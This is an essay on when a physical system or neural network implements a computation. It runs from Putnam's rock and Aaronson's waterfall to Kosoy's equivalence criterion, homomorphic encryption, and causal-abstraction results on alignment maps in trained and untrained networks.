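The problem is older than electronic computers. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can learn from physics only the structure of the world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then learn almost nothing from physics.

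Suppose a family consists of Ann and her children, Bob and Carol. Its structure is that one thing stands in a relation to two others. We can define a relation on three pebbles that holds from the first to the second, from the first to the third, and nowhere else. The pebbles then have the same structure as the family. Any three objects would do, because we can define a relation by listing any pairs we like. So to claim that some relation gives a collection this structure is only to claim that the collection has three members, a point Russell conceded.

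The simple mapping account is not quite so empty, because physics determines which exact state follows which, and only the grouping of states is free. But Putnam's proof shows how much free grouping alone allows.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known reply in the 1980s, mainly in answer to a similar argument by Putnam about the meaning of words. Lewis held that some properties are natural, meaning that the things that share them are really alike, while most are arbitrary lists of cases. Mass and charge are perfectly natural, or close to it. The longer a property's definition in terms of perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is. A claim about structure is informative again if it concerns only natural relations, since whether one pebble is heavier than two others depends on the pebbles. Natural properties would also break the tie in Watanabe's theorem.

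On Lewis's view, which properties are natural is an objective fact that physicists discover. But the states of a real computer are far less natural than mass and charge. When a variable in a laptop's program has the value 5, the relevant charges may be in the processor or in a memory chip, and the operating system may have just moved them. A physical definition of that state would have to include much of the laptop's wiring. Putnam's state a has a far shorter definition: any exact state that the rock passed through in the first or third minute after noon.

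Lewis could forbid definitions that refer to a particular rock and a particular time. Defining Putnam's state would then require an enormous list of exact particle arrangements, which would make it much less natural than the laptop's state, as it should be. But this judgment would depend on the length of the definition, and someone would still have to choose the maximum length.

### A bucket of water that sells Coke

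In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith presented a triviality argument that accounts for inputs and outputs. In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller explains it with a vending machine that accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells Coke for 15 cents. The machine needs three states, one each for holding nothing, 5 cents and 10 cents.

Godfrey-Smith replaces the machine with a bucket of water. Each coin dropped into the bucket leaves the water in a new exact state, with ripples that depend on all the coins so far. We can group all the water states produced by coins that would leave a vending machine holding 5 cents, and do the same for the other two amounts. Then we add an output device that releases a Coke in response to the right ripples. The mapping covers every sequence of coins up to some length, so it also holds for what the bucket would have done with other coins.

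Godfrey-Smith concluded that there must be some limit on which physical states one may group together. He thought this would force functionalists to give something up, because they like to treat the description of a mind's functions as independent of its physical details. They may not have to give up much, since a limit on grouping the states of one system need not stop brass cogs and silicon chips from implementing the same automaton.

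As a test for the limit, Schiller proposes that two physical states may count as the same computational state only if swapping them would leave the system's behaviour unchanged. A vending machine returns to its empty state whether it has sold a Coke for three 5-cent coins or for a 10-cent and a 5-cent coin. The two resulting physical states differ slightly, but swapping them would make no difference to later customers. Suppose, however, that somebody built the bucket's output device for runs of three coins. If we replaced the water that had received two coins with water that had already received three, the next coin would make ripples that the device could not recognise.

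An anonymous reviewer objected that any two states satisfying the original mapping should pass this test automatically. Schiller replies that a swap changes the bucket's physical outputs, so someone would have to redo the mapping. But a device built for longer runs would already cover the new ripples, and the bucket would pass until those runs ended too. The test seems to detect only that the device relies on a finite list. Measuring how much work the device does would be more direct.

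### Does the waterfall save any work?

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson asks how someone would use a waterfall to play chess. The waterfall takes each initial state to a final state, so one could label an initial state with a chess position and the final state with a good move, but whoever writes the labels has to know the move already. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and needs about the same time and memory. Using a chess computer, by contrast, only takes pressing keys and reading a screen, and nobody could find good moves with so little work without the computer.

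Whether this conjecture is true does not depend on what anyone thinks about waterfalls, so it gives the intuition an observer-independent basis. Nobody has proved it, but it would be very surprising if a waterfall helped.

Complexity theorists have a similar problem when they compare the difficulty of two tasks by translating one into the other. If the translator can solve the task itself, the translation is no evidence of their relative difficulty. Theorists therefore use a weaker translator, such as one limited to logarithmic space (enough memory for a few counters). Aaronson concludes more generally that calling two computations equivalent is informative only if the translator is too weak to carry out either of them.

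David Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, makes the same point with whole numbers. If matching steps were enough, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on would implement any program, with each number standing for one step. But somebody must run the program elsewhere to find out what each number stands for, so Manheim argues that the computation happens in that run and not in the list. A commenter objects that the mapping does nothing to the popcorn or the rock, and that a brain can think without anyone writing down a mapping.

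This is a good objection to the claim that the computation happens wherever somebody constructs the mapping, but it does not affect a test that measures the mapping regardless of who made it. Another commenter suggests comparing the Kolmogorov complexity of a record of a brain's activity, given a record of a sandstorm, with the complexity of the brain's record alone. If the first is a tiny fraction of the second, the sandstorm may really be emulating the brain. But this ratio ignores running time. A very short program can print a billion digits of π, so even a perfect record of a computer calculating π would shorten the description of those digits only slightly.

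The way a mapping grows is more revealing. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, distinguishes systems that memorise, whose descriptions get longer as they cover more outputs, from systems that know, whose descriptions stay the same length. The distinction also works for mappings. The rock's mapping needs a new entry for every step, while the mapping for a laptop is finished once it describes how the laptop represents data. (Choi's own measure, which gives rocks a score near zero, depends on the choice of a domain and a level of description.)

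Aaronson's test is about which function a system computes. A computer that looks up its moves in a table and one that searches through possible games could both save somebody work, so the test would not distinguish between their methods.

### Recovering one run from another

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to whole runs in a comment on LukasM's post. Let M₁ and M₂ be two machines that compute the same function, and let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the complete records of the states they go through on input x. The machines are algorithmically equivalent if there are simple procedures A and B such that, for every x,

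- A, with access to h₁(x), can produce any requested part of h₂(x)
- B, with access to h₂(x), can produce any requested part of h₁(x)
- A and B cost far less than running M₁ or M₂ on x from the beginning.

Suppose two insertion sorts differ only in that one stores its list backwards. In a list of 1,000 items, the item at place 3 in one program is at place 998 in the other. Converting one place to the other takes one subtraction, while running either program takes hundreds of thousands of steps, so the two programs match, as they should.

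Mergesort and insertion sort should not match, but they come close. Given the list 5, 8, 3, 6, insertion sort produces 5, then 5 8, then 3 5 8, then 3 5 6 8. Mergesort sorts the two halves into 5 8 and 3 6 and then merges them. Insertion sort also produces 5 8. It never produces the block 3 6, but removing 5 8 from its final list leaves 3 6.

For a long list, we can find a single entry of such a block without removing anything. We use binary search to compare two of insertion sort's lists, repeatedly halving the range where the entry could be. This takes on the order of (log n)² steps. For a million items, that is about 400 steps, while mergesort takes about 20 million. The reverse direction also works, because each list that insertion sort builds combines at most about 20 of mergesort's blocks.

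Kosoy's criterion therefore treats mergesort and insertion sort as the same algorithm if insertion sort's record contains only the list after each insertion and mergesort's contains only the blocks after each merge. Recording every comparison may distinguish them, because the number of comparisons insertion sort has made by a given point depends on how disordered the list was, and there is no obvious quick way to compute that number from mergesort's record. So the result depends on what is recorded, much as Blass and colleagues found that the choice of states can determine whether two programs match.

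The criterion probably gives the right answer for the sieve of Eratosthenes and AKS, since there is no obvious shortcut from a list of crossed-out numbers to the polynomials that AKS uses. Kosoy said she had only just thought of the criterion and suggested trying different limits on time and memory.

### Easy problems and the choice of encoding

LukasM worries that computational complexity behaves strangely for very easy problems. If running a program from scratch takes almost no computation, no decoding procedure can take much less. For example, a circuit that computes "and" for two bits does one step of work, and reading its inputs and output takes about as much.

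Kosoy suggests limiting the decoder to logarithmic space, but this limit is too loose for sorting. One can find the third-smallest item in a block by counting, for each item, how many others in the block are smaller. This is slow but needs only a few counters. The decoder can therefore work out any of mergesort's blocks, or any of insertion sort's lists, from the input alone, without using the record it receives. It can also calculate the timing by counting. So the two algorithms match for a reason that has nothing to do with their methods.

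LukasM also worries about how to describe the waterfall. Factoring is trivial if we write every number as a product of primes, and decoding chess from a waterfall is trivial if the description lists a good move next to each state. Aaronson would answer, correctly, that the second description is no longer just a description of a waterfall, but LukasM suspects that we would need a theory of which encodings are natural.

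Kosoy replies that the most natural encoding is raw sense data, and that the remaining freedom in how to represent the data has only a minor effect. The second point is persuasive. If a procedure that needs little computation can translate between two encodings, using either will usually lead to the same verdict, so nobody has to find the one correct encoding. But raw sense data from a laptop might be a picture of a plastic case, and to find the computation inside, somebody has to decide where to put a probe.

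### Physical information

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini restrict the mapping by information instead of decoding effort. Their robust mapping account requires a system's physical states to carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the corresponding computational states do.

Turing's wheel, which has three positions and a brake, shows what this could exclude. Over four steps there are 16 possible sequences of brake settings, but the wheel can end in only three positions, so its final position does not show which sequence occurred. Chalmers's tape recorder stores every brake setting, so on the robust mapping account it carries too much information to implement the wheel. So does the bucket, whose ripples depend on every coin so far. Putnam's rock carries too little information if its state leaves open what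 happens next, because a passing cloud could change what happens next.

This improves on banning artificial mappings by name, and because it applies to each step, it can also separate two methods of computing the same function. But an actual wheel also carries traces of its past, such as a warm brake that shows somebody used it recently. If every particle counted, the wheel would carry too much information about its past to implement itself. One could treat warm and cold brakes as the same state, but someone defending the tape recorder could likewise treat all recordings that lead to the same position as one state. The account needs a principled reason for ignoring the warmth of the brake but not the contents of the tape, and that reason can't just be that ignoring the warmth gives the right answer.

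### Computing under encryption

With ordinary encryption, one has to decrypt data before computing with it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets one compute on the encrypted data itself, and only decrypting the result requires the secret key. Mui (2025) explains in *Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials* that it is enough if adding or multiplying encrypted numbers also adds or multiplies the numbers they hide. Multiplying two bits gives "and", subtracting a bit from 1 gives "not", and one can build every computation out of these.

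Mui hides the numbers in pairs of polynomials, but a toy version works with whole numbers. Suppose the secret key is 101. To decrypt a number, divide it by 101 and check the remainder: an odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. The number 308 leaves 5, so it hides a 1, and 507 leaves 2, so it hides a 0. Their product is 156,156, which leaves 10 and therefore hides a 0, the correct answer for "1 and 0". Whoever does the multiplication doesn't need to know the key. (Real schemes are much harder to break and have to stop the remainders from growing too large.)

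jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, develops a thought experiment of Aaronson's about a computer that runs a conscious mind under such encryption. Adele Lopez, a commenter, prefers to leave consciousness out and imagine a simulated robot that keeps track of its surroundings. While the key is next to the computer, decoding is easy, and the computer is presumably still running the simulation. Now move the key a centimetre away, then another, until it is a light year away, and finally destroy it. Nothing in the computer has changed, so it is hard to believe that the simulation stopped at any point. Yet if the encryption is secure, nobody can now decode the run in any feasible time.

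According to jessicata, this leads to a choice between three odd conclusions. Either nobody could efficiently work out what such a mind believes, even from everything that is real, or reality has more computing power than physics, or reality contains more information than physics. A commenter on the post replies that the exact state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks, even if nobody could efficiently calculate one from the other. On this view, the fact that something is hard to decode does not show that physics doesn't determine it. jessicata answers that the rainbow may not be hard to decode, and that if it is, it raises the same puzzle.

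The commenter's distinction is the right one for the narrower question of whether the computer is running the program. Kosoy requires that a simple decoding procedure exist. This can't mean that somebody must be able to find the procedure, because then destroying the key would stop the program, which is absurd. A decoder with 101 written into it is short and fast whether or not anybody remembers the number, so destroying the key makes no difference. Lopez similarly relies on the length of the mapping's description, not on how hard the mapping is to discover.

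Allowing decoders that nobody knows does not commit us to saying that a rock implements every computation. Manheim describes how one could "find" a mind in a sandstorm by combining a record of the mind with a record of the sand, bit by bit, and storing the result. Combining the stored string with the record of the sand then gives back the record of the mind. But the stored string is as long as the record of the mind, so it has to grow with every step, whereas a fixed encryption key can serve for a very long run.

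An encrypted program probably would not count as the same algorithm as the original, because Kosoy's criterion for sameness requires decoding in both directions. The record of the original run does not contain the large numbers that appear in the encrypted one, and there seems to be no way to get them without repeating most of the encrypted run. So the encrypted run would contain the original computation without being equivalent to it, which seems about right.

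### Which computations the universe is running

Kosoy and Alexander Appel later worked on a formal account of which programs the universe runs. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), they wanted an AI agent to be able to locate itself in the physical world without a special rule linking physical states to its observations. Kosoy explains the basic idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The test compares what the physical world would be like if a program output 0 with what it would be like if the program output 1. If the world would look completely different in the two cases, the universe is running the program, and if it would look the same, there is no reason to think so.

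In between, the overlap gives a probability. Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the probabilities of a physical outcome x if the program outputs 0 or 1. The distance between the two distributions is

d = ½ Σ |p₀(x) − p₁(x)|,

where the sum is over all outcomes. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability one can give to the program's not running is 1 − d. For example, suppose a faulty screen shows the program's output correctly 90 per cent of the time and shows the other digit the rest of the time. Then d is 0.8, so the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.2. For a rock and a chess program, d is presumably 0, and the limit of 1 rules nothing out.

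For many programs at once, a construction called the bridge transform starts with a joint belief about the programs' outputs and the state of the physical world. It adds the set of combinations of outputs that the physical facts leave open. Switching to any other combination in that set must not contradict the original belief. A program counts as running if its output is the same in every combination in the set.

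This avoids choosing a mapping for each system. Each hypothesis about physics includes its own connections between physical states and programs, and the agent gives more weight to simpler hypotheses and learns from evidence. A hypothesis that tied a waterfall's molecules to the output of a chess program would be extremely complicated, so it would get very little weight. This approach therefore also relies heavily on simplicity, and measuring simplicity requires a reference machine.

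An encrypted program would presumably count as running, because different outputs would lead to different encrypted numbers, and the distance d does not depend on how hard it is to tell them apart. The number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy doubts that this number is well defined. If a computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, for example, it is unclear whether it is running one copy or two.

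But the theory is about outputs, not methods. A printed answer depends on what the program outputs, just as a screen does. Anyone who knows that mergesort and insertion sort always give the same result also has to count both as running whenever one is. One could treat intermediate results, such as the list after the third merge, as the outputs of separate programs. But the theory works only for outputs about which the agent has Knightian uncertainty, where a range of probabilities is open instead of a single one. With ordinary probabilities, more or less every program counts as running all the time. In a comment below *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is, roughly speaking, always yes. What counts as running therefore depends partly on what the agent doesn't know.

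The original theory also required an agent to hold that additional computations never make things worse, with the odd consequence that the destruction of the universe was always the worst possible outcome. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove this requirement.

The original version of Kosoy and Appel's theory can establish that the universe is running a given program, but never that it isn't. They accept this because a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further computations. The theory therefore wouldn't support the claim that a waterfall is running a human mind, but it couldn't refute it either.

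## Whether neural networks can be matched to any algorithm

Researchers can test whether an artificial neural network meets the counterfactual condition on implementation. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation, change any of them, and run the remaining layers to see what difference the change makes. Nobody can do the same with a rock, by putting its left half into a chosen microscopic state and watching what the right half does next. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard observe that cognitive scientists can only imagine such access to a brain, whereas with networks the only limit is computing power.

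Networks also have many separate parts that affect one another, as Chalmers's stricter definition of implementation requires. They are therefore a good test of whether triviality arguments still work against such definitions.

### Editing a computation as it runs

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a task from animal psychology. Someone sees two pairs of things and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match, and also if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have so far failed. One obvious method is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1:

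- B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, and 0 otherwise
- C, the output, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. If we set B₁ to 0 and leave everything else alone, B₂ is still 0 and the output changes to 1. An interchange intervention is an edit like this that sets a variable to the value it would have on another input. Here the 0 could come from the input 0, 1, 0, 0, whose first pair differs.

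Geiger, Harding and Icard also design a small neural network for the task. For each pair, one unit in its first layer holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, and another holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first. Both hold 0 instead of a negative number. If a and b are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs, the later layers compute

|a − b| − 0.99(a + b),

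again with 0 in place of a negative result. An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first layer holds 0, 0, 0, 1. So a is 0, b is 1, and the output is 0.01, which means no. If we replace the first two units' values with the 0 and 1 they hold on the input 0, 1, 0, 0, the first layer becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. Then a and b are both 1, the formula gives −1.98, and the network outputs 0, which means yes. This edit has the same effect as editing B₁ in the circuit.

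When this works for every such edit, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. In general, suppose τ translates the states of a detailed model L into the states of a simpler model H, and ω translates edits of L into edits of H. Causal abstraction requires that, for every permitted edit i,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If we edit the detailed model, run it, and translate the result, we must get the same thing we get by translating the edit and running the simpler model with it. Putnam's mapping between a rock and an automaton only had to match a single unedited run.

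### Redefining the variables

In the hand-made network, each variable of the circuit has its own units. This is rare in trained networks, because training tends to spread each piece of information over many units. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs, they could not find B₁ and B₂ in any sets of individual units, but they did find them after rotating the axes of the space of activations.

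An alignment map is an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates belong to B₁, some to B₂ and some to nothing in the algorithm. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two inputs and convert both sets of activations. They copy B₁'s coordinates from one run into the other, convert the result back into activations and let the remaining layers run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

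A rotation seems harmless, but some redefinitions change much more. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit that does the same task by a shortcut. Its variable D₁, like B₁, is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal. Its variable D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. As it stands, this shortcut circuit does not match the two-step circuit, because changing D₁ has no effect on the output.

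We can make them match by redefining the variables. Let the new B₁ be D₁, and let the new B₂ be 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. No information is lost, because the new variables determine the old ones. To set the new B₁ to 0, we set D₁ to 0 and replace the rule for D₂ with "1 if A₃ and A₄ differ". On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, this gives the following values.

| | Two-step circuit | Shortcut circuit | Shortcut circuit, redefined |
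|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0, C = 0 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 |
| B₁ set to 0 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 | D₁ = 0, D₂ = 1, C = 1 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 |

After the redefinition, every edit of the two-step circuit has a counterpart in the shortcut circuit. But getting the effect of changing one value requires replacing a whole rule, and D₁ was idle all along. Most people would probably deny that the shortcut circuit uses the two-step method. Banning non-linear redefinitions would exclude this one, because in ordinary arithmetic the new B₂ is 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂, which contains a product.

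### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what follows if there is no restriction on alignment maps. Take any task and any algorithm for it. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of every neural network that meets five conditions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with all finite strings of text.
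2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some set of activations in that layer would make the network give that output.
4. The network is large enough to have a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
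5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers edits that copy values from runs on actual inputs, including runs that somebody has already edited.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the design behind most language models, almost certainly meets the second condition before training if its activations have unlimited precision. Language models can in theory violate the third, because some words might never get the highest probability whatever the activations are, but this seems rare in practice.

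The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the two-step circuit. We number the inputs by reading their digits in binary, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is input 13 and 0, 1, 0, 0 is input 4. If a layer has three coordinates, one for B₁, one for B₂ and one spare, we choose an alignment map under which each coordinate alone identifies the input. A run on input 13 then has the coordinates 13, 13, 13, and copying B₁ from a run on input 4 changes them to 4, 13, 13.

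No unedited run has the combination of coordinates 4, 13, 13, so we can choose which activations it stands for. B₁ is 0 for input 4 and B₂ is 0 for input 13, so the algorithm would output 1. We therefore choose activations that make the network output 1. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and because activations vary continuously, there are infinitely many, enough for every combination to have its own.

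The alignment map already contains the algorithm's answer, and the network only has to output it. Putnam did the same for a single run of a rock, and this construction also does it for every edited run. It avoids Chalmers's argument about size too, because a coordinate with unlimited precision can hold a record of any length. Real computers round activations to a limited number of digits, so the theorem strictly applies only to idealised networks.

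If we accept unrestricted maps, two large enough networks that compute the same function match exactly the same algorithms, however differently they work. Running the same algorithm then means only computing the same function (extensional equivalence), as it did when Chalmers added a tape recorder and a dial to a machine.

### Matching trained and untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues looked for maps by training them, gradually adjusting each map until edits to the network had the effects that an algorithm predicted. They then tested the map on new inputs. Of the three kinds of map they tried, the simplest assigned individual units to the algorithm's variables, the next allowed rotations, and the most flexible was a neural network that can also be run backwards.

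Sutter and colleagues began with a network of three layers, each with 16 units, which had learned the task with two pairs almost perfectly. (The items to compare were lists of four numbers instead of single digits.) With rotations, the two-step algorithm matched the third layer much less well than the earlier ones. With the non-linear maps, it matched every layer almost perfectly. A researcher who used only rotations might have taken the poorer match in the third layer as a discovery about where the network makes its comparisons. They then tried networks that still had their random initial weights. The most flexible maps scored over 80 per cent on these networks, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

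The same thing happened with four models from Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can study at every stage of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task during training, but those with 31 million and 70 million never do. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. They also matched it to the two smaller models after training, although less accurately than before.

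In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use known methods. The inputs were three pairs, and the right answer was yes if the first and second pairs both matched or if the second and third both did. One algorithm checks each of these two conditions separately and answers yes if at least one is true. The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the remaining pairs does, and answers yes if both are true. Some networks were trained to respond to edits of chosen units as the first algorithm would, and others as the second would. With rotations or individual units, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly in the layer trained for this, while the rival algorithm scored only about 65 or 75 per cent. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched either sort of network almost perfectly. This may be their most damaging result for a theory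 of algorithmic similarity, because the networks had learned different methods and the non-linear maps did not distinguish them.

No kind of map worked for one of the algorithms for the task with two pairs. This algorithm copies the first of the four lists into its intermediate variable and does everything else in one step. Accuracy was about 50 per cent with every kind of map. When a non-linear map was trained on 1.28 million examples, it could not exceed 55 per cent even on those examples, but when it was trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99 per cent on them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to learn the complicated function that the proof requires.

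They also checked whether the network had lost the first list. No two of the 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations, so the list could still be recovered in principle. But the network gave similar activations to inputs with the same matching pairs. In the third layer, the closest of these were about 45 times nearer to each other than the closest inputs with different matching pairs. The failed match therefore reflects a real feature of the network, which kept the results of its comparisons and nearly discarded the lists.

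The experiments go beyond the theorem by showing that training can often find the maps, and that some of these maps also work on inputs they were not trained on. They also include networks that cannot do the task, which the fifth condition excludes. Causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to agree on unedited runs, so an untrained network does not implement the algorithm by this definition, however well the edited runs match. The theorem is an objection to the definition when maps are unrestricted, while the results for untrained networks are an objection to the usual test, in which a high score on edited runs counts as enough.

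### Control and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard know of the theorem and are inclined to accept even the most liberal definition of implementation. They start from the view that explaining something means knowing what would happen if one changed its causes. Any match gives us that knowledge, because anyone who has the map can set B₁ without disturbing B₂ and can predict the output. They suggest reading the proof positively, as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm.

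But this kind of control is cheap. As with Aaronson's chess-playing waterfall, whoever makes the map has to know the answers already.

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not claim that every implementation explains much. They point out that we usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning, not just explain one fixed set of responses. Suppose a child can do the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she uses the two-step method and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also manage with shapes and arrows. A match that holds only for the inputs used to find it gives no reason to expect this. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that this helped predict how the models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. In one such version, the model must judge whether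 a price given in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this proposal. Their main tests on Pythia used new sentences but reused names from the maps' training data. When they tested the maps on new names, they could no longer match the untrained model with 410 million parameters to the algorithm. The trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a rotation, so testing prediction on new names distinguished the network that had learned the task from the one that had not.

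It is less clear that prediction can distinguish two algorithms for the same function. In the experiment with three pairs, every test input used fresh random numbers, and the wrong algorithm still matched almost perfectly. More unusual inputs might have revealed that it was wrong, but only if the network made mistakes on them. Two correct algorithms predict the same output for every input, so if a network always answers correctly, we cannot tell from its answers which one it uses. The evidence would have to come from errors, edits, or how the network changes with further training, which Geiger, Harding and Icard also mention.

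They remark that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that stayed near 50 per cent, but most of the searches succeeded, though some took effort. With the smallest untrained Pythia model, for example, the search made almost no progress for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly improved. In one of five further versions of the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues found no good match even though the model had learned the task, and they attributed this to poor training of the map. So we cannot rely on trivial matches being too hard to find.

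### False matches with linear maps

If only linear maps were allowed, the theorem would no longer apply. This restriction would also fit some of the evidence from Pythia. As the 410-million-parameter model learned to complete the sentences, the score with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible maps scored near 100 per cent from the start.

Networks do not always store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks recorded each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, with the positions nested like the layers of an onion. A linear map would miss this structure. Researchers who use simple maps can therefore overlook real variables, but if they use flexible maps, they can find variables that play no part in what the network does. Sutter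 and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two risks.

Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman. Nothing in the model depends on this neuron, so the model's output doesn't change.

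A linear map can nevertheless make the model appear to choose a singular verb for men and a plural one for women. Suppose the extra neuron, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model has a number signal, n. It writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −1. We can describe the activations by two coordinates, g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for the man and 1 and −2 for the woman. If we copy the woman's first coordinate into the run about the man, his coordinates become 1 and 0. Since n is the sum of the two coordinates, it is now 1, and the model writes "are".

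*Parasite Features* is named after variables like this one, which combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always combine two such directions if the inputs in each group lie close enough together, relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. It also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

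They then found such variables in real models. In a version of Pythia with about a billion parameters, they linked the sex of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb. That match is obviously spurious, but the one they found in Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, might have misled people. This model adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a plausible guess is that it carries a 1, as children learn to do. If so, because adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and adding 18 and 11 does not, copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers, using rotations, could not find a carry variable in this model. *Parasite Features* allowed a rotation followed by any invertible linear change to just two of the coordinates, and the edits then worked much better.

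Two further results suggest that the model does not use this variable. Removing the two coordinates lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random ones left it at about 99.1. The carry could also be linked to changes of a size other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would need. A model can sometimes make up for a missing part, so the first result is strong evidence but not proof.

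Calling a match false requires evidence about the network besides the match itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a parasite feature as a combination of causally independent directions, and they admit that independence is hard to define in a neural network. They can appeal to English grammar for the sentences about men and women, but for addition they had to check whether the model needed the variable. That check does not depend on anyone's purposes, and it also distinguishes the two circuits for comparing pairs. Removing D₁ from the shortcut circuit would change none of its outputs, whereas the two-step circuit needs B₁.

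### When several algorithms match

As Sutter and colleagues report, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. A theory that gave every network a single algorithm would have to choose between such matches. It could not rely on finding a unique match, because even that could be false, as *Parasite Features* points out.

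Some differences between matches are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study matches that give each of an algorithm's variables its own block of coordinates. They prove that every such match survives if we re-describe each block separately and then rearrange the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such match.

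Their example of a damaging change resembles the shortcut circuit. Take two variables, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, and replace X₁ with a variable Y₁ that is 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ. Setting X₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of X₂ into Y₁, rather than giving one variable a fixed value. Once researchers have a match, they can use the theorem to determine which changes of description they can safely ignore, but it does not give conditions under which a network has only one match.

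Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test of whether two networks work in the same way that does not require naming an algorithm. It is based on the principle that two explanations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both. They make a variant of the first network by altering parts that do not affect its answers on the task, so the variant should use the same method. They then check whether the first network's activations are more like those of its variant or those of the second network, measuring similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. They do the same starting from the second network, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

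If the two networks share a method, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known methods: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and check the result, while the other two count the numbers and look for duplicates. For each algorithm they produced 100 networks of varying design. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The sorting methods came out as partly alike even though the test was given no information that they all sort, which is close to the graded similarity that people have wanted from a theory.

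They also compared language models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had examined the models' internals and concluded that the Pythia models share one mechanism for this task and OpenAI's GPT-2 models share another. The test results largely matched that conclusion, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence than the result for lists, because the models in each family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever method they use.

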